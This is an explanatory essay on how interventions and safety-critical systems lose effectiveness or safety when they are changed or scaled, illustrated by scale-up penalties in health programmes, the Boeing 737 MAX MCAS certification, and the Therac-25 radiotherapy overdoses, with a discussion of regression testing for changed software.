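A *scale-up penalty* is the share of a programme's trial effect that is missing when somebody delivers it at large scale. Lane, McCrabb and colleagues (2021), in *How effective are physical activity interventions when they are scaled-up*, calculated the share that remains:

share kept (%) = (effect at scale ÷ effect in the trial) × 100

One case is Healthy Dads, Healthy Kids, an Australian weight programme for fathers and their children. In the first trial, fathers in the programme took 2,139 more steps a day than fathers in the control group. In the larger version, which moved the workshops from a university to local schools, the difference was 1,258 steps. The programme therefore kept 58.8% of its effect on fathers' daily steps, a scale-up penalty of 41.2%.

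That figure is also the median of the nine measures, from six programmes, that Lane and colleagues could compare. The lowest was 25%. The highest, 132%, comes from the same programme, where the children's advantage rose from 1,228 steps a day to 1,625. An earlier review of obesity programmes that Lane and colleagues cite found a median of 51.3%. Six out of ten exercise programmes still significantly improved at least one measure of activity at scale.

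The median is a rough guide because the nine numbers behind it are very different. EuroFIT, a health programme for men that grew out of a Scottish trial with football clubs, had 69% of the original trial's effect on physical activity at 12 weeks and 106% at 12 months, so whether it showed a scale-up penalty depends on when the effect was measured. For two of the nine measures, the original trial's effect was not statistically significant, which makes the ratio uncertain. For two others, the larger study had no control group.

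### Losses that changes to the content do not explain

The 40% or 50% drop in effect after scale-up cannot be confidently attributed to changes in the tested programmes. All ten programmes in the review had changed in some way, so there is no unmodified group to compare them with. There are also other reasons to expect a smaller effect.

The participants differ when a programme expands. A trial of an exercise programme may recruit people who have a lot to gain, while the larger programme also reaches people who already exercise. One Chinese programme in the review expanded to three more school years. Delivery also tends to weaken, because researchers often have money, staff and expertise that ordinary services lack. In Kenya, salaries were paid late and monitoring visits were missed, which can happen even when the contract or manual stays the same. New participants and new operators are modifications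 too, and keeping a programme's content fixed does not prevent the losses they cause.

Part of the apparent loss may also arise because reviewers choose programmes whose trials gave statistically significant results. Suppose that every programme has a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and that each trial measures it with a standard error of 0.1. An estimate must then be at least about 0.196 to be statistically significant, and about half of the trials will reach that threshold. Their average estimate will be about 0.28, because the lower estimates have been excluded. If those programmes are repeated without any changes, the average result will be about 0.2, which is more than a quarter lower even though the programmes are just as effective as before.

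Lane and colleagues included only programmes whose first trial had found a significant effect on physical activity, so this illusion probably affects their figures to some extent. It is less clear whether officials also favour programmes with impressive first results. In the survey by McCrabb and colleagues, funders had paid for large-scale delivery of 29% of the programmes with a significant main result and 45% of those with no effect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of ways researchers had publicised their findings predicted scale-up much better. The Kenyan comparison avoids this problem because both arms began together and nobody picked either for its good results.

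### Fidelity and adaptation

People who run tested programmes disagree about how strictly to copy them. Supporters of strict copying, or fidelity, argue that researchers seldom know which components produced the trial result, so someone who cuts a session to save money may remove one that the result depended on. McCrabb and colleagues note that few trials are large enough to separate the contributions of individual components.

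Others argue that an exact copy can fail because its surroundings are different. *The what, why and when of adapting interventions for new contexts* (Copeland, Littlecott and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which adapted programmes were on average more effective than unadapted ones. The rural trial of keepin' it REAL, in which only the rewritten lessons reduced drug use, is consistent with this. However, a better average does not show that any particular change works, and teams that adapt a programme may also be better at delivering it. According to Moore and colleagues, research into which kinds of adaptation help has been inconclusive because teams report so little about what they changed.

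Copeland and colleagues also give a counterexample. When Sweden adopted the American Strengthening Families Programme, the Swedish team doubled the number of children in each session. This made the programme cheaper and easier to run, but it probably changed how the groups worked and so made them less effective. If Gorman's doubts about the original American results are justified, even an exact copy would have had disappointing results. Still, convenience is a poor guide to which changes are minor, because a logistical change such as a larger group may alter the treatment in a programme that works through group sessions.

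It is more useful to distinguish a programme's form, such as the number of sessions or the wording of a contract, from its function, which is what the form is meant to achieve. If Bold and colleagues are right about the union, the Kenyan Ministry kept the form of the trial contract but lost its function, because teachers no longer believed that their jobs depended on their work. Following the document strictly would not have helped. An adaptation that made the contract credible again might have helped, but it would have needed testing.

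### When the ADAPT guidance calls for a new trial

The ADAPT guidance by Moore and colleagues sets out steps for deciding whether a changed programme needs a full re-evaluation.

The team first considers the original evidence, because a weak evaluation, or one by the programme's own developers, leaves more doubt than a good independent trial. It then compares the old and new settings in the respects that affect how the programme works. For example, researchers evaluated ASSIST, a smoking prevention programme, in English and Welsh schools. It later ran into difficulties in Scotland, where smoking rates had by then fallen much lower. Colombia may be a closer match to the original setting than Scotland, although it seems more distant, because smoking is common in its schools.

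The team then lists its planned changes and considers whether together they would preserve the programme's mechanism. If the changes would substantially alter it, Moore and colleagues advise also using guidance for developing new programmes. If not, and little uncertainty remains, the team can go straight to full delivery and collect evidence on the results as the programme spreads. If uncertainty is high, the team may need a new evaluation of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and delivery.

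Before committing to a full evaluation, a team adapting a programme weighs what it would learn against the expense and delay. It also runs a pilot to see whether the adapted programme is feasible. When a British team piloted a version of Healthy Dads, Healthy Kids for a multi-ethnic population, it struggled to recruit enough participants and find skilled facilitators, and decided not to proceed without further changes. If a pilot goes well but substantial doubt about effectiveness remains, the team should consider a full evaluation, by randomised trial or another robust method. Teams that cannot afford one can use cheaper methods to address the doubts that matter most, such as measuring outcomes without a control group.

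Moore and colleagues also want teams to keep monitoring a programme after it has spread. Ten years after the trial of a national exercise scheme in Wales, routine data showed that social and economic differences in who engaged with it had grown.

The procedure is sensible, but it leaves much of the judgement to the people who want to use the programme. Moore and colleagues set no threshold for high uncertainty, and those people do not have to convince an outside authority, as a developer must under the Common Criteria. Copeland and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers and three practitioners to inform the guidance. They failed to recruit any policymakers for the interviews, but did consult them at other stages of the work.

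By these standards, which Moore and colleagues published a decade later, Kenya's plan needed a new trial. The earlier results came from randomised trials, but the change of operator affected what was supposed to motivate the teachers. The government agreed to a new trial but hired the 18,000 teachers four months after it began, before there were any results. It made them permanent a month before the researchers gave pupils the final tests.

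## The Boeing 737 MAX: a flight-control function enlarged after its safety assessment

An aircraft maker must convince a regulator before airlines may fly a modified design. In the United States that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights a faulty sensor reading caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assessed the dangers of an MCAS failure early in the design, but it left much of that assessment unchanged when it expanded the function in March 2016.

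### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger, more efficient engines than earlier versions of the 737, which was first certified in 1967. The old engines already hung close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic majority staff, explains that this changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the wing, and small sensors on either side of the nose measure it. If the angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

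The new engines tended to push the nose up further when the plane's angle of attack was already high. Pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken during wind-up turns, a test manoeuvre flown at high speed, although FAA rules require the resistance to change smoothly. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. It lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

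Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. They trim the aircraft by setting the stabiliser itself so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the column. A stabiliser far out of position can overpower the elevators.

MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. It read that angle from one of two sensors without comparing it with the other. Pilots could stop or reverse its movements with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds later. Another pair of switches disconnected the electric trim.

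### How a safety assessment ranks a failure

A *system safety assessment* is the manufacturer's analysis of how a system can fail and whether the design makes dangerous failures rare enough. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, describes how Boeing assessed MCAS. Engineers first list the ways a function can fail and rank each by its worst effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. They then trace individual faults to their effects, and trace dangerous outcomes back to the faults that could cause them.

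The ranking determines how rare a failure must be and what protection the design needs. Boeing ranked the loss of MCAS as minor and allowed it a probability of one in a thousand. It ranked unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category for remote events that might reduce control or increase the crew's workload.

Boeing ranked the failure as hazardous in some rarer flight conditions, so its probability could be no more than one in ten million, or 10⁻⁷. Boeing met this limit partly by counting the 10⁻³ chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, which allowed the system itself to fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) objected that this was not a standard way to meet the requirement. The review team had members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

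The "major" ranking also depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would re-trim immediately and follow the procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. A failure that is major when pilots respond in four seconds may be catastrophic when they take much longer, so the pilots' response was part of the configuration that Boeing assessed.

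### How the function grew

Boeing's analysis of MCAS failures covered Revision C of the software, which had values only for high speeds, like an earlier MCAS on a 767-based military tanker. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speeds. Boeing added low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

According to press accounts, one activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees in the first version and 2.5 degrees in the enlarged one. They also report that the first version required both a high angle of attack and a high g-force to activate, and that Boeing dropped the g-force requirement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes the change as an extension to low speed and to 1g, the force people feel in level flight, where the g-force requirement would always have prevented activation.

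The table shows the effect of the new limit, assuming that both versions moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, the rate the review gives for MCAS.

| | First version | Enlarged version at low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of one activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Time to reach the limit | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Movement if pilots respond after 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| Movement if pilots respond after 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

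Flight recorders from the two accidents show first activations of ten and nine seconds, which fits the higher limit.

### Which assumptions the change affected

In the first version, the stabiliser moved no further if the pilots were slow to respond, although the aircraft would keep gaining speed until somebody corrected it. In the enlarged version, the stabiliser moved another 0.27 degrees for each second of delay until it reached the limit. Boeing reasoned that pilots would respond within four seconds, after the stabiliser had moved only a little over one degree, and that they could easily overcome this.

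The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The guidance typically allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these figures, and it cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. According to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. The test took place more than three years before Boeing enlarged the function, so the assumption about response time was already doubtful when Boeing applied it to the more powerful version.

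Boeing also concluded that several unwanted activations would be no worse than one, because pilots would return the aircraft to trim after each. If pilots reversed only part of each movement, the remainders would add up. For example, if MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots undid 1.5 degrees, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees out of position after three rounds, further than a single activation could move it. With a limit of 0.6 degrees, the same correction would have undone each movement completely.

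On the Lion Air flight that crashed in Indonesia, automatic nose-down movements occurred more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. In 2016, people at Boeing had questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated MCAS activation, but the House Transportation Committee found that their colleagues did not investigate the concern thoroughly enough. The chief project engineer who approved the design did not know that MCAS could activate repeatedly or that it relied on a single sensor.

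On earlier 737s, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could produce false warnings but could not make MCAS lower the nose. When Boeing analysed failures of these sensors for the MAX, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. It had already ranked that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. This reasoning was flawed because one sensor fails far more often than two fail together, and one faulty sensor was enough to make MCAS lower the nose. On the Lion Air flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian Airlines flight about 59 degrees higher.

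The false reading also set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers moved the stabiliser directly to imitate MCAS, so the test pilots faced none of these alarms. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how the combination would affect pilots' responses.

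Another crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight with the same fault and landed safely, which is some evidence for Boeing's view that pilots could deal with the failure. But that crew disconnected the electric trim only after MCAS had activated several times, and they worked through three emergency checklists. The Ethiopian crew also seems to have disconnected the electric trim, but while the aircraft was still out of trim. Pilots then have to turn a trim wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabiliser has to move. Recorder data suggest that the crew later reconnected the electric trim, after which MCAS activated again.

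### Boeing's case that the hazard had not increased

Boeing says it evaluated the enlarged function. The NTSB reports in a footnote that after the March 2016 change, pilots re-evaluated the preliminary hazard assessments in a motion simulator, and the hazard category stayed the same. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version after Revision C. Both accounts can be true if pilots flew the simulator but nobody added their findings to the safety assessment. The reviewers had limited access to some information, so they may have missed a record.

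Even on Boeing's account, the re-evaluation was too narrow to support the old ranking. The simulator sessions re-tested whether pilots could counter the strength of the stabiliser movement. Because the sessions left out the alarms, they could not show how long an unprepared airline crew would take to identify the cause while alarms were sounding. They also did not re-test the reliance on one sensor.

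Boeing also gave another reason for not revising the safety assessment: high speed was the worst case. A stabiliser movement of a given size does have a stronger effect at high speed, because faster air exerts more force on the tail. But the low-speed movements were about four times as large, and an aircraft flies relatively slowly just after take-off, when its crew has little time or height to recover. Boeing would have needed to show that high speed was still the worst case under the new limits.

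Boeing did not fully assess the crew's workload with MCAS and a faulty sensor together, or design tests to find out whether pilots could understand and manage the function. It did not see MCAS as new, partly because the tanker already had it, although the two versions differed in important ways. Reusing software in a machine with different protections also contributed to the Therac-25 radiotherapy accidents of the 1980s.

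### What the regulator knew

Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA in meetings in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). The article describes the US transport department inspector general's timeline of the certification (DOT OIG, 2020). The House Transportation Committee goes further, finding that in 2013 Boeing deliberately kept MCAS from counting as a new function to avoid extra cost, certification work and pilot training.

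Only part of the FAA then learned of the enlargement. Courthouse News reports that staff involved in flight tests knew of the change, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing submitted no certification documents on the changes, including the function's much greater power to lower the nose. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed extension.

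On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA agreed. Its training board did not fully understand what MCAS did, so it could not properly judge what training pilots needed.

The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. American law lets the agency authorise a company's employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated that review to Boeing. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The international reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They can't prove this, but the FAA's engineers could hardly question the extension of MCAS because they had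 not heard of it.

In a later report on the certification, DOT OIG found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first accident. DOT OIG also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which suggests that better compliance with the existing rules would not have been enough.

### How the rules limit what is re-examined

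The FAA approved the MAX by amending the 737's existing *type certificate*, the approval of an aircraft design, instead of issuing a new one. Under the *changed product rule*, the maker has to show that the changes and the areas they affect meet the requirements, but it doesn't have to reassess unaffected parts. Sometimes the maker can meet older requirements instead of the current ones.

Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors for the MAX, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so under the rule they were neither a change nor an affected area. But MCAS depended on them completely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore proposed that manufacturers also be required to examine the areas that affect a change. Any change impact analysis that traces only how a change affects existing parts can show that a new function leaves those parts undisturbed, but not whether they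 are reliable enough to support it.

The MAX's certification basis also listed exceptions to about 40 regulations, including parts of the current rule on crew alerts. Boeing argued that differences from the previous 737 might confuse pilots. This assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the older model, but Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the Ethiopian Airlines first officer had gone straight to the MAX.

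The FAA asked whether the many differences between the two models might together require more training. Boeing replied that the guidance did not require it to consider cumulative effects, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016. FAA guidance on when a change is large enough to need a new certificate focused on structural alterations, not on software or the role of the crew.

There is a good case for limited re-examination, because older components have long service records and a full review of every unchanged part would make safety improvements slower and more expensive. The international reviewers accepted that the rule worked for discrete changes. They recommended that makers and regulators assume a change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew, until shown otherwise, and that the depth of the assessment match the effect of the change. The maker would then have to justify any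 claim that earlier test results still apply.

### What changed after the accidents

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and does not activate repeatedly. The first two safety issues listed in the FAA's summary of its review (2021) were reliance on a single sensor and repeated activation.

The return to service also included simulator tests of how long pilots take to respond to an MCAS failure, which had been the most important assumption. Senate Commerce Committee staff, whose investigation began with information from whistleblowers, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests.

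In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires makers of large airliners to give the FAA the design details, failure modes and safety assessment of any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. Pilots' manuals must describe these systems. Manufacturers must also report later changes to the design or analysis that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must set milestones during certification for checking whether a system has changed enough that it should count as novel.

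These duties would have covered the enlargement of MCAS. Even if Boeing had believed that the hazard category was unchanged, it would have had to report the new limits, because the duty applies to the design as well as to the maker's conclusions about it. A maker still has to judge whether a change is material, so smaller changes may go unreported.

The Act kept amended type certificates and required the FAA to work with other countries' regulators on revising the changed product rule. In August 2024 the FAA adopted a new rule on system safety assessments, based on proposals an advisory group had made more than 20 years earlier. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to act on those proposals faster. Delegation also continues, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years.

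The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Congress then exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting certification, the 7 and the 10. In exchange, it required all MAX aircraft to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. The deadlines for these additions are counted from the date the FAA certifies the MAX 10, which it had not done by the end of 2025.

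## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and faults introduced by software changes

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), developed the software from that of earlier machines but left out many of the hardware protections those machines had, so a fault in the old code could kill. Boeing's change to MCAS differed in that it gave the function itself more power, without re-examining the sensor it relied on.

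Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They could not get detailed information about how AECL developed its software, so they inferred much of this from letters and testimony.

### Old code without the old protections

A medical accelerator treats shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it aims the electrons at a target that turns them into X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a cone-shaped filter that evens out the X-rays also absorbs most of them. On the Therac-25, a turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the beam came on at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive a huge overdose.

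AECL and the French company CGR developed the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to older accelerators. The computer made the machines more convenient, but they kept their interlocks, devices that stop the beam from turning on when something is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all the interlocks, relying on software to make the same checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code. AECL also reused Therac-20 routines for electron treatment.

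The Therac-20 already had at least one dangerous fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, noticed that fuses and circuit breakers on its Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week and then not for months. After the Therac-25 accidents, he worked out that students were editing the treatment settings in unusual ways, and that some of these edits triggered the same fault that had caused overdoses on the newer machine. The Therac-20's separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault had only been a nuisance.

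The older machine's years without injuries were evidence about its code and interlocks together, and proved little about the code alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fault occurs in one treatment in 1,000 and that the interlocks fail to stop the beam one time in 10,000. An overdose then happens once in ten million treatments, and a hospital will almost certainly never see one. Without the interlocks, the same code causes an overdose once in 1,000 treatments. A log of blown fuses would have been better evidence about the code alone, but AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not even know that the two machines shared routines.

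In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without giving a reason, and seems to have considered only hardware failures. The quality assurance manager later told hospitals that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but under questioning he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

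The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required AECL only to notify it before selling the Therac-25. In such a notification, a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. The law thus allows evidence about one product to support the sale of another. That reasoning is weak when two machines do the same job but one relies on software for protections that the other has in hardware.

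### Six overdoses

Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses in the table are later estimates.

| Date | Clinic | Dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
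| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts, minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
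| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications from the overdose |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a fault in one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but AECL modified the switch system and the software that read it. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

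The Yakima clinic received these modifications in September 1985. When a patient there developed striped burns three months later, the staff investigated her chemotherapy and X-rayed her heating pad. AECL wrote to them that the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The unsupported claim that the modifications were a large improvement had made the overdose harder to recognise. The clinic's physicist later explained that the staff had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned after such an improvement.

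Nobody established the cause of the first three accidents. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton accident, because that accident closely resembled the one in Yakima in 1987.

### How quick editing caused an overdose

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that she should have typed "e" for electrons, and corrected it. The program then went wrong as follows:

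1. When the operator reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the program marked data entry as complete.
2. The program looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. It set several magnets in turn and ran a delay routine for each. The routine looked for edits only while a certain flag was on, but it switched that flag off at the end of its first run. The program ignored any edit made while it was setting the remaining magnets.
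4. Within the eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The screen showed the correction, and a separate part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. Once the magnets were ready, the program found data entry marked as complete and went on to the next stage. The beam settings were still those for X-rays, and the program apparently did not check that they matched the turntable.

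The beam saturated the radiation detectors, which then read far too low. At the first accident, the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that 6 of 202 units had been delivered. AECL's documentation did not explain the code, and the machine often paused for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who was getting up to find help, felt another shock.

The clinic had used the machine for two years and treated more than 500 patients before this happened. The fault appeared only when someone edited quickly, and the operator had become faster with practice. AECL had also made fast entry easier. Operators complained before the first machine was installed that typing the treatment plan took too long, so AECL let them copy existing values by pressing the return key. After the second accident, Fritz Hager, the clinic's physicist, reproduced the fault. An AECL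 engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

### How a one-byte counter skipped a safety check

The Yakima accident of 1987 involved a different routine. In the turntable's third position, called field light, a mirror replaced the treatment equipment and ordinary light showed where the beam would fall. The operator then had to give a "set" command to return the turntable to the treatment position.

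While the machine waited, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero.

The program stored the counter in a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the program did not detect that the turntable was still in the field-light position, and it allowed the beam to come on at full energy. The patient should have received 86 rads in total.

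If operators gave the command at random moments, it would coincide with a zero at most about once in 256 times. A tester who repeated the step 100 times would have had at least about a 68% chance of missing the fault, since (255/256)¹⁰⁰ is about 0.68. AECL corrected the fault by making the program set the variable to a fixed nonzero number on each pass.

### Why repairing the editing fault was not enough

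AECL had known about the editing fault for nine months by then. In April 1986 it wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch underneath with tape. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers. AECL's permanent repair made the program check for edits until it had set all the magnets, and added a variable to show whether the cursor had left the command line. Neither change affected the counter in Set-Up Test, so the corrected editing code could have passed every test of quick editing while the counter still returned to zero.

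AECL had not yet installed these corrections at Yakima, so the accident there was not a failure of a repaired machine. AECL's quality assurance manager said the full package of planned changes would have prevented the overdose. This is plausible, because the package included a new circuit that would cut off the beam after one abnormally high pulse, independently of the software. The circuit would have protected the patient even if no one had known about the counter.

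The FDA had also been pressing AECL about its testing, and AECL replied in September 1986 that it had no single test plan for the software. The FDA then learned that AECL did not intend to apply its new test procedure to later modifications, and insisted on rigorous testing after each one. When AECL submitted test results for the editing repair in 1987, the data appeared to show that the repair did not work. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly and agreed to repeat the test.

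In February 1987, at the FDA's request, AECL advised hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The advice stood until August. The final plan added hardware interlocks and an independent sensor for the turntable's position. The Hamilton clinic's consultant had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six accidents. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing software flaws one by one as they were found did not make the machine safe. Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, 30 years after the accidents, that engineers still often replace hardware interlocks with software.

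### What recall figures show about software changes

In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of these (79%), a software change made after the product was first distributed had introduced the defect.

The 79% figure shows that a manufacturer who tested only the first release would have missed most of the defects behind these recalls. It does not show how often changes cause defects, because the FDA counted recalls, not all the changes that manufacturers made. The 192 recalls would be nearly one for every ten changes if manufacturers made 2,000 changes, but about one for every thousand if they made 200,000. The figure also does not show that changes are unusually risky, because software goes through many versions. If a manufacturer releases one original version and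 nine updates, each equally likely to contain a defect that leads to a recall, updates will account for 90% of recalls even though no update is riskier than the original.

More recent data do not provide a comparable percentage. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted 3,715 recalls with software-related causes among devices cleared as equivalent to existing products. These included 3,103 recalls labeled "software design", 157 labeled "software design change" and 126 labeled "software change control". The two labels that mention changes cover under 8% of the total. But an update can introduce a design defect, and the labels do not seem to record when a defect arose, so the low share is not evidence that manufacturers have become better at changing software. Dix, Ramachandran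 and Oppenheimer (2016), in *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic?*, report a 214% rise in "software change control" recalls since 2010. That rise may reflect few cases, since the label is rare in Chen and colleagues' data.

In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) followed 373 devices, such as heart implants, that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021 the FDA had also approved 10,776 modifications to them, and only 1.2% were of the type that requires clinical data. Each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall (95% confidence interval 15% to 44%).

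That association may not be causal. Heavily used devices may attract both more modifications and more recalls, and manufacturers have more to modify in a troublesome device. Two-thirds of the modifications concerned manufacturing processes, so the result is limited evidence about software in particular. The study does help estimate what share of modifications cause problems. The devices had 193 recalls, so even if a different modification had caused each one, fewer than 2% of modifications would have led to a recall during the study. Recalls probably understate the problems that devices cause, however.

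### Choosing which tests to repeat

Repeating every test after every change can be slow and expensive, so software engineers try to identify the tests a change could affect. They begin with *change impact analysis*, in which they trace the parts of the software that use the changed code, share its data or depend on its timing, and the safety claims that rely on those parts. The FDA calls a similar step regression analysis, in which engineers review requirements, designs, source code and earlier tests to decide what to run again.

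Engineers then use *regression-test selection* to choose which existing tests to repeat. A simple rule is to repeat every test that runs any of the changed code. The table shows this rule applied to an invented radiotherapy program with five tests, after an engineer has changed the function that sets the magnets.

| Test | Functions that the test runs | Repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give an X-ray treatment | Read form, set magnets, check turntable | Yes |
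| 2. Give an electron treatment | Read form, set magnets, check turntable | Yes |
| 3. Return from field light | Check turntable | No |
| 4. Clear the form | Read form | No |
| 5. Print the treatment record | Print record | No |

A selection of tests is *safe* if it includes every existing test whose result the change could alter. Tests 3, 4 and 5 never reach the changed function, so they run the same instructions as before. Their results must also be the same if the inputs, stored data, hardware and timing have not changed and the program always responds to the same conditions in the same way. The engineer can then skip these three of the five tests without losing any information.

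The Therac-25 did not meet that condition. Several parts of its program ran at the same time and shared variables without proper coordination, so a result could depend on when the operator pressed a key. The hardware had also changed. If AECL had reused a Therac-20 routine unchanged, a rule that selects tests only for changed code would have skipped it, even though the interlocks around it were gone. An impact analysis that included the hardware could have listed every danger the old interlocks guarded against and identified what, if anything, now prevented each one.

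Even safe selection cannot find a fault that no existing test would reveal. Suppose the invented program lets operators correct the form, and this feature has the Tyler fault. Because no test covers corrections, tests 1 and 2 pass and the other three would too, so running the full set would not help. Test 3 would also miss a counter like the one at Yakima unless the test happened to give the "set" command on the 256th pass.

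New features are especially likely to have this problem, because engineers wrote the old tests before the features existed. Here somebody has to write a sixth test that enters "x", changes it to "e" within eight seconds and compares the beam settings with the turntable position. The test's writer has to think of that sequence in advance. A more general method is to specify that the beam and turntable must always match, and have a computer try many sequences of edits at different speeds.

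### The FDA's advice on changed software

The FDA advises manufacturers to revalidate software after any change, however small, because a local change can affect the whole system. Validation means gathering evidence that the software consistently meets its users' needs. The manufacturer should analyse the change and its effects on the rest of the software, then run enough regression tests to show that "unchanged but vulnerable" parts still work. Riskier devices need more validation, preferably by people who did not design the software. Good records of the original design and tests reduce the work, but AECL had few of them.

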